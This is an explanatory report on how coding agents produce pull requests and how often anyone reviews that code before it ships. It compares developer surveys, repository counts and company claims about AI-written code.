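# How many software developers have AI agents write all their pull requests, and whether anyone reads the code before it ships

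## How coding agents differ from code completion, and what happens to a pull request

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task in ordinary language, edits the project's files, runs its tests and can submit the finished change by itself. AI tools have helped developers write code since 2021, but the early ones suggested a few lines at a time, and the developer saw each suggestion before accepting it. An agent delivers the whole change at once, and the developer can read it, ask a colleague to read it, or ship it unread.

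Software engineers now disagree sharply about whether it is acceptable to ship code that nobody has read. Figures on how often this happens conflict, partly because surveys, company statements and repository records measure different things. To interpret the figures, readers need to know roughly how a change gets from an idea to users. The process is much the same whether a person or an agent writes the code.

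### From an edit to a release

Suppose a company has an internal web page that lists its sales, and the sales managers want to narrow the list to a range of dates. (The example is invented, but small changes like this make up much of ordinary software work.)

The company keeps the page's code in a repository, a shared store that holds the files and the history of every change to them. To add the filter, a developer makes a branch, which is a separate line of work split off from the main version, edits the files there and saves the edits in batches, or commits. She then opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page of the Microsoft-owned service that hosts a great many repositories, defines this as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. The pull request displays a diff, the line-by-line record of what the change removes and adds. One piece of it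 might look like this, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

```
- rows = load_sales(region)
+ rows = load_sales(region, from_date, to_date)
```

A working filter would also touch the file that draws the page and the file that holds the tests, perhaps thirty lines in all.

Opening the pull request usually starts automated checks, such as tests, a trial build, and scans for known kinds of mistake. A test might set the filter to March and confirm that no April sales appear. But tests only catch problems their author thought of. If the code treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, the page omits the month's last day of sales and the test still passes. A person reading the diff might notice this, and might also ask whether the managers meant the date of the order or the date of payment, which can't be determined from the code.

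Review is the step for such questions. A colleague opens the diff and comments on particular lines, and the author replies or changes the code until the colleague is satisfied. The colleague then records an approval, which lets the change go ahead. At Google, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), reviewers approve a change by marking it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Merging adds the change to the shared code, and a release delivers that code to users, minutes later at some companies and weeks later at others. If the filter breaks the page, the team can revert (undo) the change.

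Project administrators can require a certain number of approvals, or passing checks, before a merge, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. They have to turn these requirements on, and by default people with administrator rights can bypass them. Administrators can also let GitHub merge a pull request automatically once it meets every requirement, so no person acts at the final step. Some organisations require more approvals for riskier changes, such as a change to payments rather than a change to a report page.

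### Writing the filter with code completion

On 29 June 2021, GitHub released a trial version of Copilot, a tool that suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed (GitHub, 2021). That same day, Visual Studio Magazine (2021) described it as code completion and likened it to IntelliCode, an earlier Microsoft tool of that kind.

With a code completion tool, the developer opens the file that fetches the sales and starts typing a line. The tool suggests the next four lines in grey. She reads them, presses a key to accept them, then deletes one and writes her own in its place. She then does the same for the page and the tests. The result is AI-assisted code. She decided where each piece went, and she has seen every line at least once by the time she opens the pull request.

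A developer may see a line of suggested code without understanding it. If she is in a hurry, she can accept a twelve-line function based on its name. Still, the tool waits for her to act after each suggestion, so she keeps returning to the code. Many teams also expect her to look at the change again before anyone else sees it. In the Google process that Sadowski and colleagues describe, the author views the diff and the results of automated analysis before sending the change to a reviewer.

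### Writing the filter with a coding agent

With a coding agent, the work starts with an instruction, often an issue, which is the written task description that software teams already use. For example, an issue might read, "Add a from-date and a to-date to the sales page. Show the current month by default." The developer assigns the issue to the agent. In its publicity for Copilot's coding agent, GitHub contrasted this with help inside the editor and compared it to handing an issue to a teammate.

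The agent then works alone. GitHub said at launch that its agent starts a virtual machine, copies the repository, searches for the relevant code and pushes commits to a draft pull request, updating the description as it goes. The developer can follow its progress in a session log. When the agent finishes, it tags her for review, and if she leaves comments, it revises the code. OpenAI's agent works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, after which the user could review the result, ask for revisions, open a pull request or put the changes straight into her own copy of the code. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote that a Codex user enters a prompt and gets a diff back eight to ten minutes later (Willison, 2025).

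A coding agent can turn an instruction into a finished pull request without anyone looking at the code. People's opportunities to read the code come only after the pull request is finished.

| Step | Code completion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The developer sees each suggestion as she accepts it | The agent edits; the developer may watch the log |
| Opening the pull request | She has seen every line and can look over the whole diff | Often nobody has read the diff |
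| Automated checks | No reading needed | No reading needed, though some settings make a person start the checks |
| Review | A colleague is the second person to read the code | The developer, a colleague or an AI reviewer reads it, or nobody does |
| Approval and merge | A verdict on code that its author knows | A verdict on code that may have had no human reader |

When OpenAI launched Codex, the company said it was "essential for users to manually review and validate all agent-generated code". GitHub built safeguards into its own agent. The agent could push only to branches it had created, and the developer who asked for a pull request could not approve it. Automated workflows on the agent's changes ran only after a person pressed a button, because such workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets.

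In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators run the workflows without anyone clicking the button, since waiting for a click slowed the agent's feedback from tests (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still tells users that their own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number and that another reviewer must approve it. This rule applies only in repositories that require approvals. In others, the developer who typed the instruction can merge the date filter without opening the diff.

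When someone does open the pull request, reviewing it differs from reviewing a colleague's work. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that a human author knows the reasons for a change and the reviewer checks them, whereas an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In the date filter, the agent had to pick either the order date or the payment date. It may have picked sensibly, but unless the instruction specified the date, no person made that choice, and the reviewer has to notice that there was one to make.

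The two ways of working overlap more than the table suggests. A developer can run an agent in a terminal on her own computer and inspect each edit as the agent makes it, which is closer to completion than to delegation. In 2025, OpenAI distinguished real-time pairing from delegating tasks and expected the two to converge. So we can't tell how much code a developer sees just from knowing that she "uses agents".

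### From completion in 2021 to daily agent use in 2026

Agents that open pull requests reached ordinary customers over a few months in 2025. OpenAI released Codex as a research preview on 16 May. Three days later, GitHub released its coding agent in public preview (GitHub, 2025). GitHub extended it to all paying Copilot subscribers on 25 September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

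Use then grew fast. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, compared the site's 2025 survey with a shorter one from April 2026 and found that the share of respondents using AI agents at work every day rose from 14% to 37%. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that between May and July 2026, 68% used coding agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly.

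The gap between 37% and 68% probably comes more from differences in the surveys' respondents and questions than from a few weeks of growth. Stack Overflow asked about agents in any kind of work, and its respondents included students and academic researchers. JetBrains asked professional developers about coding agents. Neither figure measures the share of code that agents write, since a developer who gives an agent one small fix a day counts as a daily user.

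Studies of AI and programming from before 2025 mostly concern completion tools and chatbots. They are useful as history, but findings about developers who accepted suggestions line by line do not apply to developers who receive finished pull requests.

### What review was for before agents, and how light it was

Formal code review began at IBM, where Michael Fagan described what he called inspections in 1976. A group met to go through the code line by line, with planning and preparation beforehand and rework and follow-up afterward. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule. Most companies later moved to the looser style of review that pull requests support, where one or two colleagues look at a diff when they have time.

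Developers have long said that they review code to find defects. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. Another 39% put improving the code first, meaning things like readability and consistency. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the two researchers classified concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six of the 570 comments dealt with a high-level defect, and five with security.

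*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, relies on this evidence. It also cites a later Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", in the sense of deep errors of logic. The evidence is real, but the number of comments is a crude measure of a review's value. One of those five security comments may have prevented more trouble than all the comments about naming. Some of the benefit may also come before anyone comments. A manager in Bacchelli and Bird's survey thought that having to explain code to peers improved the code, and that the process mattered more than the result.

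Review also spread knowledge. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced code review at Google, whose main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, which made that knowledge more likely to stay in the company. Newcomers learned from review too, and Google developers in their first year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues.

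Code review was also meant to control who could change what. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the product in secret. Google required approval from an owner of the files. Review serves this purpose even when the reviewer finds no problems, as long as a second, accountable person agrees to the change.

Reviewing human-written code often involved little reading. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed the whole review process in under four hours. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. In a small survey, all 44 respondents called review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Review was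 this light even though Google required it and took it seriously. The study left out changes without a reviewer, so these figures describe only changes that were reviewed. Elsewhere, some human-written changes were merged without any review.

Code review had not become more rigorous by the time agents arrived. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing brief discussions, few reviewers and quick approvals. It would therefore be wrong to compare agent-written code with a past in which colleagues studied every line.

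In the older arrangement, the author knew the code. A quick look at 24 lines is a reasonable check when the person who wrote them has already thought them through and works nearby. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing, and that finding defects required more understanding than almost any other goal. In 20% to 40% of cases, reviewers went to talk to the author in person to understand the change better.

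That remedy weakens if the author has not read the change either. Thirteen years later, Bird worked on another study of code review, this time involving agents, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). One developer in the study said that when a reviewer asks why the code does something a certain way, the answer is "AI just did this and I left it like that."

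### Four questions that headlines run together

A headline saying that AI now writes a company's code "without human review" can rest on any of four different facts:

1. Who wrote the code?
2. Did the person directing the agent read it?
3. Did a second person read it?
4. Did someone approve it?

A pull request's public record doesn't always show whether anyone read the code. For example, the developer who asked an agent for the date filter might read the diff line by line, catch the missing last day and merge the corrected code in a repository that requires no approval. The public record may then show an agent-written change with no review. The developer might instead pass the agent's work along unread, and a colleague might approve it after glancing at the green tick beside the tests. The record would then show a reviewed and approved change, even though nobody had read the code.

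Researchers can count agent-marked pull requests, which are those where the agent works under its own account or adds a co-author line. An agent that runs on a developer's own computer can submit under her name with no mark, so these counts miss some agent-written code. Reading a change usually leaves no public trace, and telemetry, the measurements that tools and repositories produce, rarely shows whether someone read the code. Researchers therefore mostly depend on asking people.

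Independent review means review by someone other than the person who wrote the change or directed the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub projects and found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. She could be counted as a reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking her own, and that choice determines whether agent-written changes get independent review more or less often than human-written ones. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot treats her like an author. That seems the better choice when the question is whether a second person looked, though it can hide the fact that she read every line.

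Comments are also unreliable evidence of review. A person who writes "@copilot fix the failing test" under a pull request is instructing the agent and may not have judged the code at all. Duma and colleagues separate such commands from other human comments for this reason, but the remaining category, which they label human review, still includes remarks as brief as "thanks" and "lgtm". A human review in the records therefore means that a person left a comment or verdict, but it doesn't show how much of the code they read.

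Approval is the most clearly recorded part of a review, but it may be the weakest evidence that anyone read the code. GitHub stores the state of the diff when someone approves it, so that it can cancel the approval if the code changes afterwards. This record shows which version the reviewer approved, but not how long they looked at it. Some companies have more detailed records. Google's review tool, for example, logged when a developer opened a diff.

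The approver also no longer has to be a person. GitHub now lets its AI reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the required number, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain repositories or file paths. When it is on, a repository that requires one approval can merge an agent-written change that no person has looked at.

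## How many developers let agents write nearly all their code

In a mid-2026 JetBrains survey, about 22% of professional developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of the code they produced for work. This is the best published estimate of how many developers let agents write nearly all their code. No large survey seems to have measured how many let agents write all their pull requests. Other widely quoted figures, which range from 14% to more than 50%, are shares of code, pull requests or working tasks rather than of developers.

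### What JetBrains asked

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) is based on the same survey as the finding that 68% of professional developers use agents daily. Between May and July 2026, the company asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", what percentage they wrote "with some AI assistance", and what percentage they wrote without any. For each category, respondents chose 0%, 1%–20%, 21%–40%, 41%–60%, 61%–80%, 81%–99%, 100% or "I don't know".

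On average, they said agents had written 47% of their code in full, they had written 38% themselves with some AI help, and they had written 27% by hand. More than half wrote less than 20% of their code by hand. According to @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, 21% wrote no code without AI.

JetBrains also used cluster analysis to group respondents with similar answers. The last column below adds up each group's three averages for use in later calculations.

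| Group | Share of developers | Agent-written | AI-assisted | By hand | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% | 105% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 120% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 110% |

Agentic coders are fewer than a third of developers but account for more than half of the 47% average (0.31 × 84 is about 26 points). A typical developer in the middle group is still involved in writing most of the code.

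The text of JetBrains' article combines the 81%–99% and 100% answers, which together cover 22% of developers, so at most 22% answered 100%. The group averages narrow this down only a little. If everyone above 80% is an agentic coder, they make up 22 of that group's 31 percentage points, and the other 9 points are people who gave lower answers. If those people all chose 61%–80%, the group can reach its average of 84% with almost nobody at 100%. If half of them chose 41%–60% instead, about 8% of all developers must have answered 100%. JetBrains rounded its figures, and rounding alone could move that 8% by several points. The published numbers therefore fit a share close to zero about as well as one near 10%.

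### Which developers rely on agents most

The most experienced developers were the most likely to have agents write nearly all their code. @IT reports that 25% of developers with six or more years of experience had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 17% of those with three to five years and 18% of those with one or two. The least experienced relied more on older, AI-assisted coding, which accounted for an average of 44% of their code, compared with 36% for the most experienced.

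One likely reason is that a developer who hands over a whole task has to specify it well and recognise a bad result. This fits a broader JetBrains report from November, which found that senior developers gave their agents guidelines, specifications and ways of checking the work, as well as prompts (summarised in @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は* (2026)). But the survey didn't test this explanation, and experienced developers may have more freedom to choose how they work.

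The gaps between tools are larger. These are the shares of developers with more than 80% agent-written code, by the AI coding tool they use most:

| Most-used tool | Developers above 80% |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 32% |
| Cursor | 28% |
| GitHub Copilot | 13% |
| Junie (JetBrains) | 12% |
| JetBrains AI Assistant | 5% |

People pick tools that suit the way they already want to work, so these figures don't show that switching from Copilot to Codex triples a developer's reliance on agents. JetBrains suspects that Codex's generous usage limits attracted heavy users. Even among heavy users of Claude Code and Codex, only 46% to 57% fell into the agentic group. JetBrains sells two of the six tools, and both rank near the bottom, so the results don't favor its own products.

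Programming language matters less. Developers who mainly write Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code on average, and those who mainly write Java or Python reported 48% to 51%. C and C++ developers wrote 38% of their code by hand, compared with 27% for developers overall.

In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers were above the 80% mark, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. The worldwide figure of 22% therefore depends on how many respondents come from each region. JetBrains set regional quotas using its own estimates of the number of developers in each, and it reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. Few developer surveys take this much care over their samples. For European readers, the 16% figure is probably more relevant than the worldwide one.

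### Why the averages add up to 112%

The three kinds of code should add up to 100% of each developer's work, but their averages of 47%, 38% and 27% add up to 112%. JetBrains attributes the excess to the ranges, which it replaced with their midpoints to calculate the averages. For example, 1%–20% became 10.5%, 21%–40% became 30.5%, and 81%–99% became 90%.

A developer whose code last month was 90% agent-written, 5% AI-assisted and 5% handwritten would pick 81%–99% for the first kind and 1%–20% for each of the others. JetBrains would count her answers as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111% because each 5% share has roughly doubled.

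The simplest correction is to divide each figure by 1.12, which lowers agent-written code from 47% to 42%, AI-assisted code from 38% to 34%, and handwritten code from 27% to 24%.

This correction can also introduce errors. It would turn the developer's 90% into 80%, when 90% was right. For a developer with 5% agent-written code and 90% handwritten code, it would turn 10.5% into 9.4%, which is still too high. Since corrected figures can be too low or too high, 42% isn't clearly better than 47%, and "somewhat under half" is about as precise as the data allow.

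Midpoints probably don't explain the whole excess, either. The sum is highest, at 120%, among the AI-assisted coders, whose work is hardest to classify. If an agent drafts a function and the developer rewrites three lines of it, she might call the result agent-written, AI-assisted or both. JetBrains discarded a response only if its lowest possible total was above 150% or its highest possible total was below 80%. Someone who chose 81%–99% for agent-written code and 61%–80% for AI-assisted code stayed in the data, although those answers total at least 142%. Some of the 22% may therefore have edited much of the code they described as fully generated by agents.

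### Other estimates of how much code AI writes

Several other surveys asked what share of code AI writes, and their answers range from about a quarter to more than half. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, surveys developers at its client companies every quarter. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports the result for the first quarter of 2026, and *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (DX, 2026) covers the second. LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for software engineers, published its figures in April in *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026). The State of Web Dev AI surveys web developers, and its organiser presents the results in a blog post, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026).

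| Source | Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reock | January–March 2026 | Developers at 500+ organisations | Merged code that AI wrote | 27.4% on average |
| LeadDev | Published April 2026 | 400 engineers | Their organisation's new code made at least partly with AI | 52% of those who could answer said 25% or less |
| Greif | First half of 2026 | Web developers | Their own code that AI generated | 54% on average |
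| DX | April–June 2026 | Developers at 500+ organisations | Code that AI wrote | 52.7% on average |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | 15,000+ professional developers | Their own code that agents wrote in full | 47% on average |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different times. DX's average for early 2026 and LeadDev's typical answer from about the same time are both near a quarter, while DX's and JetBrains' figures from a few months later are both near a half. Developers' use of coding agents grew over those months. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39% between January and the summer, and the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%.

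DX's figures probably exaggerate the speed of the change, though. The company first reported that AI wrote 22% of merged code in the last quarter of 2025 (DX's *AI-assisted engineering* gives the sample as 266 companies) and 27.4% in the next quarter. Its July report gives 24% and 34% for the same two quarters, followed by 52%, so DX must have changed its sample or its method. In April, Reock explained that the company asked developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written, and that it planned to compare their answers with an automatic measure from version control. The July report groups the share of AI-written code with telemetry, but its methodology doesn't list the measure under either the survey questions or the system data. The 27.4% from April and the 52.7% from July may therefore be different measurements.

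The wording of a question can affect the result as much as when it is asked. In October 2025, Sonar (2026) asked about code that AI had generated or significantly assisted and got a figure of 42% of committed code, nearly double DX's for the same quarter. LeadDev's figures are among the lowest, even though its wording, "at least in part", was broader still and should have produced the highest. Only 4% of those who could answer put their organisation above 75%.

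This may be because LeadDev asked about the whole organisation. Engineers know their own habits but have to guess at their colleagues', and a company's total includes people who hardly use AI. Company size also matters. At companies with fewer than ten engineers, 45% of respondents said that AI tools had generated more than half of the new code. A small company often has a young codebase and few rules about tools, and one enthusiast can shift the total.

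The results of the web developers' survey depend partly on who chose to answer. CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* reports that 27% of the survey's 7,258 respondents used AI to generate 90% or more of their code, which is more than JetBrains' 22% despite the higher threshold. Greif notes that the group generating nearly all their code with AI is now the largest, after being the second smallest in 2025. But the question covered all AI-generated code, including snippets copied from a chatbot. Web developers also work mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, where JetBrains found high agent use. And people who don't care for AI tend to skip surveys about it, as the survey's introduction warns (reprinted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026)). Greif gives the average share of code generated by AI as 54% (56% in beSpacific's reprint), up from 28% a year earlier. That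 rise is more informative than the level, since the earlier edition presumably attracted similar respondents.

None of these surveys supports the idea that AI companies' claims about their own code, which run from 80% to 100%, describe ordinary workplaces.

### Surveys that measured work or tool use

Higher percentages often refer to engineering work in general, not just writing code. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, asked its readers what share of their engineering work they did using AI (The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reposts the article). Nearly 1,000 engineers answered in January and February 2026, and 56% put the share at 70% or more, according to a summary by Corsummit (2026). Engineering work includes reading old code, planning and tracking down faults, so a developer can use AI for her work, such as by asking a chatbot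 to explain an error message, without having it write any code. In the same survey, 55% said that they regularly used agents, so some of the heaviest AI users can't have been regularly delegating whole changes to them.

JetBrains' November report, based on 28,945 developers, also measured tasks. More than half of employed developers who use coding agents had an agent's help with over 60% of their development tasks in the past month, according to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. @IT mistakenly gives this result for all employed developers, but the difference is small because 90% of professional developers use agents at least weekly.

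Stack Overflow's surveys mostly measure how many people use the tools. In the April 2026 survey described earlier, 59% of respondents used agents at work at least sometimes, up from 31% in 2025. The company's larger annual survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and drew 30,903 valid responses. It asked, "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" and listed tool types to tick, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered this question ticked coding assistants or agents. The survey offered these as a single option, so it counts a person who only accepts suggested lines the same as one who delegates everything.

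Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with the tools, the survey's closest measure of how intensively people use AI. Someone could easily spend four hours a day asking a chatbot about code and still write the code herself.

DORA, Google Cloud's long-running research programme on software delivery, is another common source of AI adoption figures. Its June 2026 report covers the return on investment from AI tools. The adoption figure quoted with it, that 90% of technology professionals use AI at work, comes from DORA's 2025 survey (@IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026)).

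### From a share of code to a share of pull requests

Even an exact figure for the share of code that agents write would not show how many developers delegate everything, or how many pull requests agents write from start to finish. For example, a hypothetical company has ten developers, who each produce 1,000 lines of code and ten pull requests of equal size in a month. Agents write all of one developer's code, 80% of the code of five others, and 25% of the code of the remaining four.

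| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that agents wrote | (1,000 + 5 × 800 + 4 × 250) ÷ 10,000 | 60% |
| Developers with 100% agent-written code | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Wholly agent-written pull requests, if the other nine write part of each one by hand | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Wholly agent-written pull requests, if the other nine hand over entire pull requests and write the rest themselves | (10 + 40 + 10) of 100 | 60% |

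The company could truthfully announce that agents write 60% of its code. Only one of its ten developers has stopped writing code, but an outsider might take the figure to mean that six have. The share of pull requests that no person helped to write could be anything from 10% to 60%, depending on how the other nine developers divide their work with the agents.

Pull requests also vary in size. Uber attributes more than 70% of its change requests to agents, but Libnanews points out that this doesn't mean agents write 70% of its code. If agents mostly handle small fixes, their share of the code will be lower than their share of the pull requests.

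Agents' share of all code also depends on how much each developer produces. Suppose the developer who delegates everything now produces 6,000 lines a month, because her agents are fast. Agents have then written 11,000 of the company's 15,000 lines, or 73%. The average of the ten developers' own percentages is still 60%, since each person counts equally. JetBrains' 47% is also an average of developers' own percentages. If heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, which seems likely, then agents wrote more than 47% of these developers' combined code.

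On their podcast, the web developers Wes Bos and Scott Tolinski tried to answer the State of Web Dev AI survey's question about how much of their code AI generates (Bos and Tolinski (2026), in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*). Tolinski put his share near 90%, but only because AI writes a lot of unnecessary code. Bos wasn't sure he could give a number, since he moves between writing, prompting and reviewing, but then guessed somewhere in the seventies. If two developers who use these tools constantly have trouble with the question, other respondents' answers are probably rough too, and a five-point difference between two surveys means very little.

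None of the surveys above asked developers what share of their pull requests an agent had written in full. DX's measurement framework includes the percentage of pull requests that are AI-assisted, a much looser category, but the July report gives no figure for it. JetBrains could ask directly, "Of the pull requests you opened last month, how many contained no code that you wrote or edited?" Developers might find this question easier to answer than one about the percentage of lines, because most of them could count last month's pull requests.

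The nearest substitute is telemetry from Jellyfish, a company that analyses data from its customers' development tools. TechRadar's *AI coding tools are now the default* (2026) reports that at companies in the 90th percentile, the share of pull requests that autonomous agents produced without human intervention rose from 10% in January 2026 to 14% in February. Nine in ten companies fall below the 90th percentile, so the share at a typical company was smaller, perhaps much smaller. Two months are also too few to establish a trend.

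Jellyfish found that 64% of companies produced most of their code with AI assistance. The headline of the same TechRadar article describes this as nearly two thirds of code production shifting to AI generation, which turns a share of companies into a share of code and AI-assisted code into AI-generated code.

Jellyfish's 14% has an advantage over the surveys because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it probably misses agent-written pull requests that developers open under their own names, so the true share of wholly agent-written pull requests at those companies in February was probably higher.

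## What companies and public repositories report about agent-written code

Google and Anthropic say that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code. Using a stricter measure, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported that agents handled 11.9% of its pull requests in September 2026 with very little help from a person. On public GitHub, roughly 18% to 30% of recent pull requests carry an agent's mark, depending on which repositories the count includes.

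### What each company counts

Anthropic's share of code in the table below comes from *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, a post on the company's product site by Clinton, its deputy head of security. Willison (2026) got the company's share of pull requests from Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the wording that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used for Google's claim. The DeepMind figure comes from a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), which cites Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) collects the numbers for Snap, Meta and Microsoft.

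| Company | Date | What it counts | Figure | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not dated | Merged code that Claude wrote | About 80% | Claude and its coding tools |
| Anthropic's product engineers | July 2026 | Pull requests that Claude Tag lands | 65% | The same |
| Google | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% | Gemini models and coding tools |
| Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Pull requests handed over fully to an agent | 11.9% | The same |
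| Snap | April 2026 | New code that AI generates | At least 65% | Advertising |
| Meta, some teams | Target for early 2026 | Engineers who use AI to write over 75% of their committed code | 65% | Mostly advertising |
| Microsoft, some projects | April 2025 | Code that AI wrote | 20%–30% | GitHub Copilot |

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell coding tools, and a high figure advertises them. Snap doesn't sell coding tools, but it also had a reason to publicise its number. It cut its planned headcount as soon as it reached 65%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Employees can also have reasons to rely on AI. Jacobs reports that Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases.

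Meta's number is a goal from internal documents, and Jacobs doesn't report whether the teams met it. It is still interesting because few company figures count engineers. JetBrains found that 22% of professional developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. Meta wanted 65% of the engineers on some teams to pass a similar threshold, but included code written with any kind of AI help. Microsoft's figure is out of date because its chief executive stated it a month before GitHub released its coding agent, so it must mostly describe code written with completion and chat.

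The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The figure probably includes code from older tools as well as agents. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese repost, describes it as code that AI created or drafted, and adds that Smart Paste, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, alone accounts for more than 1% of Google's new code.

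By October, Pichai had come to call the share of code written by AI "meaningless", because he said AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). He preferred to talk about output. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Google's engineers submitted 30% more changes in the four weeks after the company launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. Pichai has a point about the share of code, but if AI is involved in every change, it becomes more useful to know how much a person was involved. DeepMind has measured something close to that.

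### One in eight pull requests at Google DeepMind

AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff fully handed over 7.5% of their pull requests to an agent in April 2026 and 11.9% in September. The hypothetical ten-developer company in the previous section could have had a similar gap between the share of code written by AI and the share of pull requests fully handed over.

News coverage often reports the same result as 88% of changes still needing a person, which is 100% minus the 11.9%. Reporters also distinguish the two groups differently. According to the Russian article, the 88% needed human correction. According to Tamindir's Turkish article, *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, they needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it directly, and the 11.9% involved very little human intervention.

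If steering counts, the 88% includes pull requests that a developer mostly typed herself as well as ones in which an agent wrote every line under a developer's direction. For example, an agent might build the date filter for the sales page, then rewrite it when the developer tells it to use the payment date instead of the order date. The share of DeepMind's pull requests in which agents wrote all the code is therefore probably higher than 11.9%, perhaps a lot higher, given how much of the code AI writes.

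For fully delegated work, though, 11.9% is the most useful figure these companies have published. It is close to Jellyfish's 14% for companies in the 90th percentile in February, although the two figures may use different definitions of human intervention. According to the Russian article, all of DeepMind's changes still went to a person before release.

### Anthropic's Claude Tag and 30,000 merges a day

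More than half of Anthropic's code now goes in through its internal version of Claude Tag, according to Clinton. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside a team's Slack channels. Wu gave the example of telling it to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request to fix each one, and notify the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. The agent then keeps doing this without anyone asking again. Wu told Willison that her 65% figure covered only the product engineering team, not all of Anthropic.

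The two companies' figures aren't comparable, though Anthropic sounds far more hands-off than DeepMind. Wu also described people working on a change together in Slack. One person asks Claude Tag for a first attempt, a designer watches a recording of the result and asks for adjustments, and an engineer finishes the work. Claude Tag lands that pull request, so it would seem to belong in Anthropic's 65%, while DeepMind would probably have put it in the 88%.

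Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic calculates the 80% figure, or whether a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then edited counts as Claude's. Clinton also says that engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of the increase may be unnecessary code, since AI tends to write more than a task needs.

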